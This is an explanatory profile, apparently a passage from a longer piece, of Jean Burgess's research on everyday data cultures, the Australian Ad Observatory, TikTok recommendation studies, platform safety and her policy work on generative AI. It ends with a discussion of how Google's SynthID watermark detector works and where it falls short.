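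In *Cultural Populism* (1992), the British scholar Jim McGuigan complained that cultural studies focused so much on what audiences did with popular culture that it neglected the companies that produced it. The same criticism applies here. People edited their sound to get past YouTube's software, but the software stayed in place. Instagram's critics won an admission but no say in the rules. On the podcast, Albury also described a bisexual trans man in a regional town who kept himself safe on a dating app by switching between two profiles, one as a man seeking men and one as a woman seeking women. He was exercising agency, but he was also doing a lot of work because the app's categories had no place for him.

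Burgess and her co-authors answer this objection in the book. They claim only that people have agency "in certain ways, at certain times and within certain constraints", and they accept that datafication affects people who barely use the technology. They also point out that workarounds can backfire. If enough people block advertisements, for example, publishers may move from the open web to the big platforms. But they reject the assumption that the companies' power is total. Media researchers made a similar mistake after the Second World War, when propagandists and their critics both imagined a mass audience that would do as it was told. Studies of actual audiences repeatedly found that people didn't.

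On the podcast, Burgess also argued that a theory in which all the harm comes from Silicon Valley will overlook abusers who use smart speakers and home cameras to control their partners. If Big Tech is Mordor, she said, then everyone else lives in Hobbiton, where nothing bad happens at home. The host was Mark Andrejevic, whose book *Automated Media* is one of the works classed as Big Critique. He seemed untroubled and called the new book "brilliant".

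This reply addresses the charge that the four of them ignore corporate power, but it doesn't settle how much everyday resistance changes. Their evidence consists of cases, which can show that people push back but not how often they succeed. Bogdanova (2024), in *Jean Burgess, Kath Albury, Anthony McCosker, and Rowan Wilken, Everyday Data Cultures*, also finds the central concept "intuitive and fuzzy", and notes that many of the people in the book, such as the pop star Lil Nas X, professional data journalists and activists, are hardly ordinary users. They have audiences, training or a cause, so they are more likely than most people to notice an algorithm and do something about it.

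## What does she now study and say about automation and generative AI?

When Burgess and Green counted YouTube videos in 2007, anyone could open the Most Viewed page and see the same list. Facebook and TikTok now choose advertisements and videos for each user, so a researcher who opens either service sees only what its software picked for one person. In much of her current work, Burgess tries to get around this with data donation, in which volunteers share records of what a platform showed them.

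### The Australian Ad Observatory

The Australian Ad Observatory, an ADM+S project that began in October 2021, collects Facebook ads from volunteers. Unlike newspaper ads, which anyone can check, these ads appear only to the people they target and then disappear. According to ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project*, Mark Andrejevic leads the project and Burgess is one of several chief investigators.

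*The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024), which Burgess co-wrote, explains how the Observatory works. Volunteers install a browser plugin. When they open Facebook on a computer, the plugin sends the researchers copies of the ads in their news feed, along with Facebook's explanation of why each ad appeared. The volunteers also give broad details such as age, gender, education and income, but stay anonymous. Software then reads any text in the images and looks for logos, so the team can search the collection for a bookmaker, say, or a political party.

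The first major use came during the 2022 federal election, when the logo software flagged an ad with three parties' logos that didn't properly disclose who was behind it. Reporters at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a partner in the project, traced the website in the ad to a candidate for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. One Nation disendorsed the candidate, and the electoral commission investigated. Without the donations, people who might have objected to the ad would probably not have seen it, and its viewers would have had little reason to suspect anything.

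In the year to 6 December 2022, volunteers donated 728,925 observations of 279,450 different ads, where an observation is one appearance of an ad to one person. Some advertisers aim narrowly. Ads from Snag Tights, a clothing brand, reached only 98 volunteers about eleven times each, while ads from the conservation charity WWF Australia reached 423 about six times each.

The volunteers were more likely than other Australians to have degrees and progressive politics, and many seem to have joined after ABC stories about the project. Men over 55 were overrepresented in the observations and women under 45 underrepresented. The plugin also missed everything people saw on their phones, though the team was working on a mobile version. One person donated 25,788 ads, while more than a thousand others donated 1,000 or fewer. The collection can therefore prove that an ad circulated, and often what kind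 of person saw it, but it can't reliably show how common the ad was across the country.

Facebook's website also made it harder for the project to observe the company. Facebook disguises ads in the code of its pages so that ad blockers can't find them, which makes them harder for the plugin to find too. About a third of the volunteers could never donate anything because Facebook gave them a version of the page that the plugin couldn't read. Changes to the site stopped or hampered collection in September and October 2022. The team also found buttons that looked normal on the screen but whose text Facebook had jumbled in the code.

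### What Meta's explanations leave out

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers its own explanations. Since 2014, users have been able to click on an ad and ask "Why am I seeing this ad?", and Meta later added lists of the interests that might have led to it. Meta also runs a public Ad Library, which has covered all active ads on the platform since 2019.

Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature* that the library shows everyone what the ads contain but very little about their targeting, while the button explains the targeting of only one ad to one person. An outsider therefore can't use these tools to find out whether, for example, loan ads go mostly to poorer people.

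The Observatory could partly make up for this because its plugin collected the private explanations from many volunteers. By February 2023 the team had more than 760,000 observations from 1,817 participants. They sorted the explanations by type and mapped which interests tended to appear together. They also went through the feature step by step as a user would, using the "walkthrough method", which Burgess had developed with Ben Light and Stefanie Duguay for studying apps.

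Meta most often gave age, gender and location as reasons, followed by interests. Education, relationship status and employment rarely came up. A reason such as "women over 25 in Australia" may be true, but it fits millions of people and doesn't explain why any of them saw that ad rather than another. The interests were far more specific. The team found 324,868 different labels, from "online shopping" to "The Great British Bake Off".

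Many of the patterns among the labels were banal, such as a cluster of console video games. But the researchers worried that combinations of interests could stand in for race, sexuality, gender or class, so that an ad could reach or avoid a group that nobody had named. They did not measure how often this happened. They concluded more firmly that the button and the library together do not sufficiently explain how Meta's advertising works.

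Burgess was first author on the journal article that followed, "Why Am I Seeing This Ad?" (2024), with Nicholas Carah, Daniel Angus, Abdul Obeid and Andrejevic. Its subtitle refers to the "affordances and limits" of explaining an automated system to one user at a time. The limits seem to deserve more attention here, since each user would still see only a single ad even if the button were better worded. A regulator looking for discrimination has to compare what different people receive.

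The researchers couldn't confirm that the donated explanations were true. The explanations came from Meta, and the researchers could compare them with who saw the ads but not with the instructions an advertiser had typed in. The results also describe Meta's system in 2022 and early 2023. Meta was already handing more of the targeting to AI, partly because Apple had restricted the tracking of iPhone users and partly because of American legal settlements over discrimination. As advertisers make fewer of the targeting decisions, a list of their choices explains less about why someone sees an ad.

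### TikTok and the problem of a shared culture

The same difficulty is greater on TikTok, because its main feed, the For You page, adjusts to each user within minutes. Burgess is an investigator on an ARC project about how this affects Australians' cultural lives. CivicGraph's grant database entry, *Australian Experiences of Algorithmic Culture on TikTok* (2026), lists her QUT colleague Patrik Wikström as the project leader. The Australian Research Council's record of the grant (2023) lists original funding of $263,104 for June 2024 to May 2027.

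The team first asked whether Australian TikTok users have anything in common to watch. In *In Search of a TikTok Baseline*, Wikstrom, Tang and colleagues (2025), with Burgess as third author, tried to find out what TikTok recommends when it knows almost nothing about the viewer. They opened the TikTok website from Sydney and Brisbane without logging in, four times a day from 18 May to 26 July 2024, and recorded about 30 videos each time, collecting 5,100 different videos in total. They labelled the contents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model that can process video, after checking its labels against those of human coders.

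Their preliminary answer was that an Australian "baseline" does exist. This fits the numbers, since four collections a day for ten weeks would produce more than 8,000 entries even from one city, so many videos must have come up repeatedly. Wikström and the others stress that ordinary users never see this baseline, because the feed starts to change as soon as someone watches anything. They treat it as a sign of how TikTok wants to look to a stranger. It can't show how much two regular users' feeds overlap.

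The team needs TikTok users for this research, so in April 2025 it launched the For You Research Project. ADM+S's *What's your TikTok personality profile?* (2025) describes the project as citizen science. The researchers want to learn what TikTok recommends, how different people make sense of it, and how creators change their work to stay visible. Participants receive a profile of how the algorithm might classify them. Offering a profile is sensible because it gives people something in return for their data, though it may attract those who are already curious about algorithms.

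Wikström and three other members of the TikTok team also joined Burgess in a short 2025 article on "diversity" in cultural recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or songs. The title listed by QUT calls diversity a "multidisciplinary keyword". Keywords have a long history in cultural studies. In 1976 the Welsh critic Raymond Williams published a book of them, about words such as "culture" whose meanings people argue over without always noticing. Diversity is a good candidate, since an engineer may count a list of songs as diverse if the songs differ, while a government may want more Australian music in it and a musician may ask which groups of people get recommended at all. A platform could improve on the first measure without improving on the other two.

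### Safety for whom?

Companies also use automation to decide what to remove and whom to trust. In "Safety for Whom?" (2022), Rosalie Gillett, Zahra Stardust and Burgess studied how five major platforms defined harm and safety, and what the companies publicly reported doing about them. The article came out of a project Burgess led. According to ADM+S's *Automating safety*, the platforms mainly promised more automated moderation to cope with the volume of material they host.

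Gillett, Stardust and Burgess argued that platforms react to outside controversies and "selectively construct matters of concern", in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023). The companies then offer solutions that justify further investment in surveillance and identity verification technology. For example, a platform can respond to a scandal about abuse by requiring every user to submit an identity document. This may deter some abusers, but it burdens people with good reasons to withhold their legal names, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner.

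The title's question matters in practice because a measure can make advertisers or regulators feel safer without doing much for the users most likely to be harmed. The evidence comes from what companies chose to publish, so it is good evidence of how they present safety but not of whether the tools worked. Some automated moderation is hard to avoid at this scale, since no company could have people check every upload. The article's argument is strongest against treating automated moderation as a complete safety policy.

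### Advising the government on generative AI

Burgess's best-known contribution to AI policy is the *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report*, which some accounts call a "Rapid Response" report. It came in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Australia's National Science and Technology Council commissioned it to examine the large language models behind chatbots and similar models that also handle images and sound. Burgess was one of its four lead authors, with Genevieve Bell, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. The report covers the opportunities and risks of these models over the following two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing in response. Twenty-four experts contributed to it, and seven peer reviewers assessed it.

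They were particularly concerned that a few large companies, mostly American, controlled the models and the computing power needed to build them, which they saw as a risk for Australia. They thought the country had real strengths in related fields such as robotics and computer vision but was relatively weak in language models. Burgess's books raise a similar concern about people who create a good deal using services whose terms they don't control, though here it is a whole country that has little control.

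In June 2023 the government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. It followed this with an interim response in January 2024 and then an expert group, which FST Media reported would help shape mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The group first met on 2 February and was to last until the end of June. In September 2024 the government proposed ten such guardrails, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it set them aside and relied mainly on existing law. The rapid report informed ministers quickly, as intended, but it was one early input among many, and it would be hard to trace any particular decision to it.

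### The GenAI Lab

Since 2024 Burgess has continued this work through the QUT GenAI Lab. The lab's *About the Lab* sets out three themes: how generative AI fits into the platform economy, how it can reflect local values, and how the public can become more capable with it.

The first theme is generative AI as part of the media business. QUT GenAI Lab's *Research* includes scholarly publishing as an example, and an ARC project on that subject began in 2025. Michelle Riedlinger leads the project, with Burgess and Aaron Snoswell as investigators, according to the QUT GenAI Lab. CivicGraph's *Generative AI and the future of academic writing and publishing* (2026) lists up to $560,939 in funding for the project, which runs to January 2028. The team is studying how generative AI changes research, from the first search to the published paper, and how publishers and research bodies respond. It plans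 to draw up principles that these organisations could share.

Academics have a stake in the answer. A researcher can now use a chatbot to find papers, summarise them and draft a new one, and the journal's reviewer can use another to assess it. Journals have set different rules about this, which is one reason to want shared principles. The investigators are also studying their own profession, so they will have to avoid assuming that the habits of academic publishing are worth protecting just because they are familiar.

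The project Burgess supervises that comes closest to addressing local values is a doctorate on care ethics in people's relationships with language models. Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts more from the needs of particular people and what they owe each other than from general rules. The student wants to turn it into something developers can use. Burgess is a mentoring supervisor, and Snoswell and Ehsan Dehghan also supervise, so the project is better evidence of what she supports than of what she thinks.

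The third theme is public education, and its clearest product is the GenAI Arcade, a website of interactive games about how generative AI works. Burgess, Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Will He took part in a workshop using the Arcade at the State Library of Queensland. ADM+S reported that participants used the games to explore the limits of AI models' knowledge, the models' environmental effects and how well they fit different cultural values. Snoswell's talk on the Arcade won a prize for best presentation at a symposium on responsible AI, according to ADM+S's *Making AI work visible with the GenAI Arcade* (2025). As in the digital storytelling sessions of Burgess's doctorate, a public institution brings in people who might not have come to the technology on their own.

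### Her views on AI

Burgess gave her broadest account of generative AI in the annual Steve Jones lecture at the International Communication Association's 2024 conference. The wording here is a paraphrase from her colleague Bruns's notes, *The Critical Role of Communication and Media Research* (2024). She described a shift from AI that analyses and classifies to AI that also expresses, communicates and acts. She said companies were building this newer AI into search engines, documents and phones, so it was becoming part of the media and might strengthen some platforms and disrupt others.

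She also asked who would pay for AI services. Users were used to free, ad-funded services, but Google was selling AI subscriptions and considering charging for AI search. In the wider debate, she was wary of hype, reflexive hostility to it, and "criti-hype", criticism that makes its target sound more powerful than it is. This wariness matches her objection to Big Critique in *Everyday Data Cultures*.

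She thought generative AI was still unsettled, so research could help shape it as well as describe it. Her example was the iPhone, which launched without an App Store. Some critics dismissed it as a limited device before the store turned Apple into a platform company. The example is a good warning against early verdicts, including optimistic ones.

The Twitter bots in her 2025 article with Dominique Carlon and Kateryna Kasianenko were home-made, but a handful of companies now supply most of the models behind chatbots. Burgess does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on the technical problem of aligning models with human intentions.

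In *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) explained a detector that Google had just announced. SynthID marks what Google's AI products generate with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can read but people can't see or hear. In text, for example, it slightly shifts the model's choices among likely words, and the detector later checks for the resulting pattern.

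The detector therefore checks only for the watermark, not for AI in general. It could recognise a picture from Google's image generator but would miss text from ChatGPT, because only a couple of products besides Google's own used SynthID at the time. If the detector finds nothing, the item may be human work or come from another company's model. Other companies had their own watermarks and detectors, so a careful user would need to try several.

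Thomson and colleagues didn't think the alternatives solved the problem. Some systems attach a record of a file's origin and edits, but the record can disappear when someone uploads the file to social media or converts it. Looking for visual mistakes such as a sixth finger works only until the models stop making them. Detectors that judge the content itself do better with essays written entirely by a chatbot than with human writing edited using AI, and they are known to discriminate against non-native English speakers. A student could be accused of cheating based on a tool that doesn't explain its result.

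They still saw uses for detection. An insurer might check a photograph of a damaged car, and a person on a dating app might check whether a match exists. But they doubted that anyone could leave such judgements to a single tool, and advised people to combine its results with other information and their own knowledge of the context. This is sound advice for a journalist with an afternoon to check a picture, but harder to follow for an emergency operator who has to decide within seconds whether a caller is real. They gave the emergency operator as an example themselves, and called for detectors that work on live audio and video for that reason.
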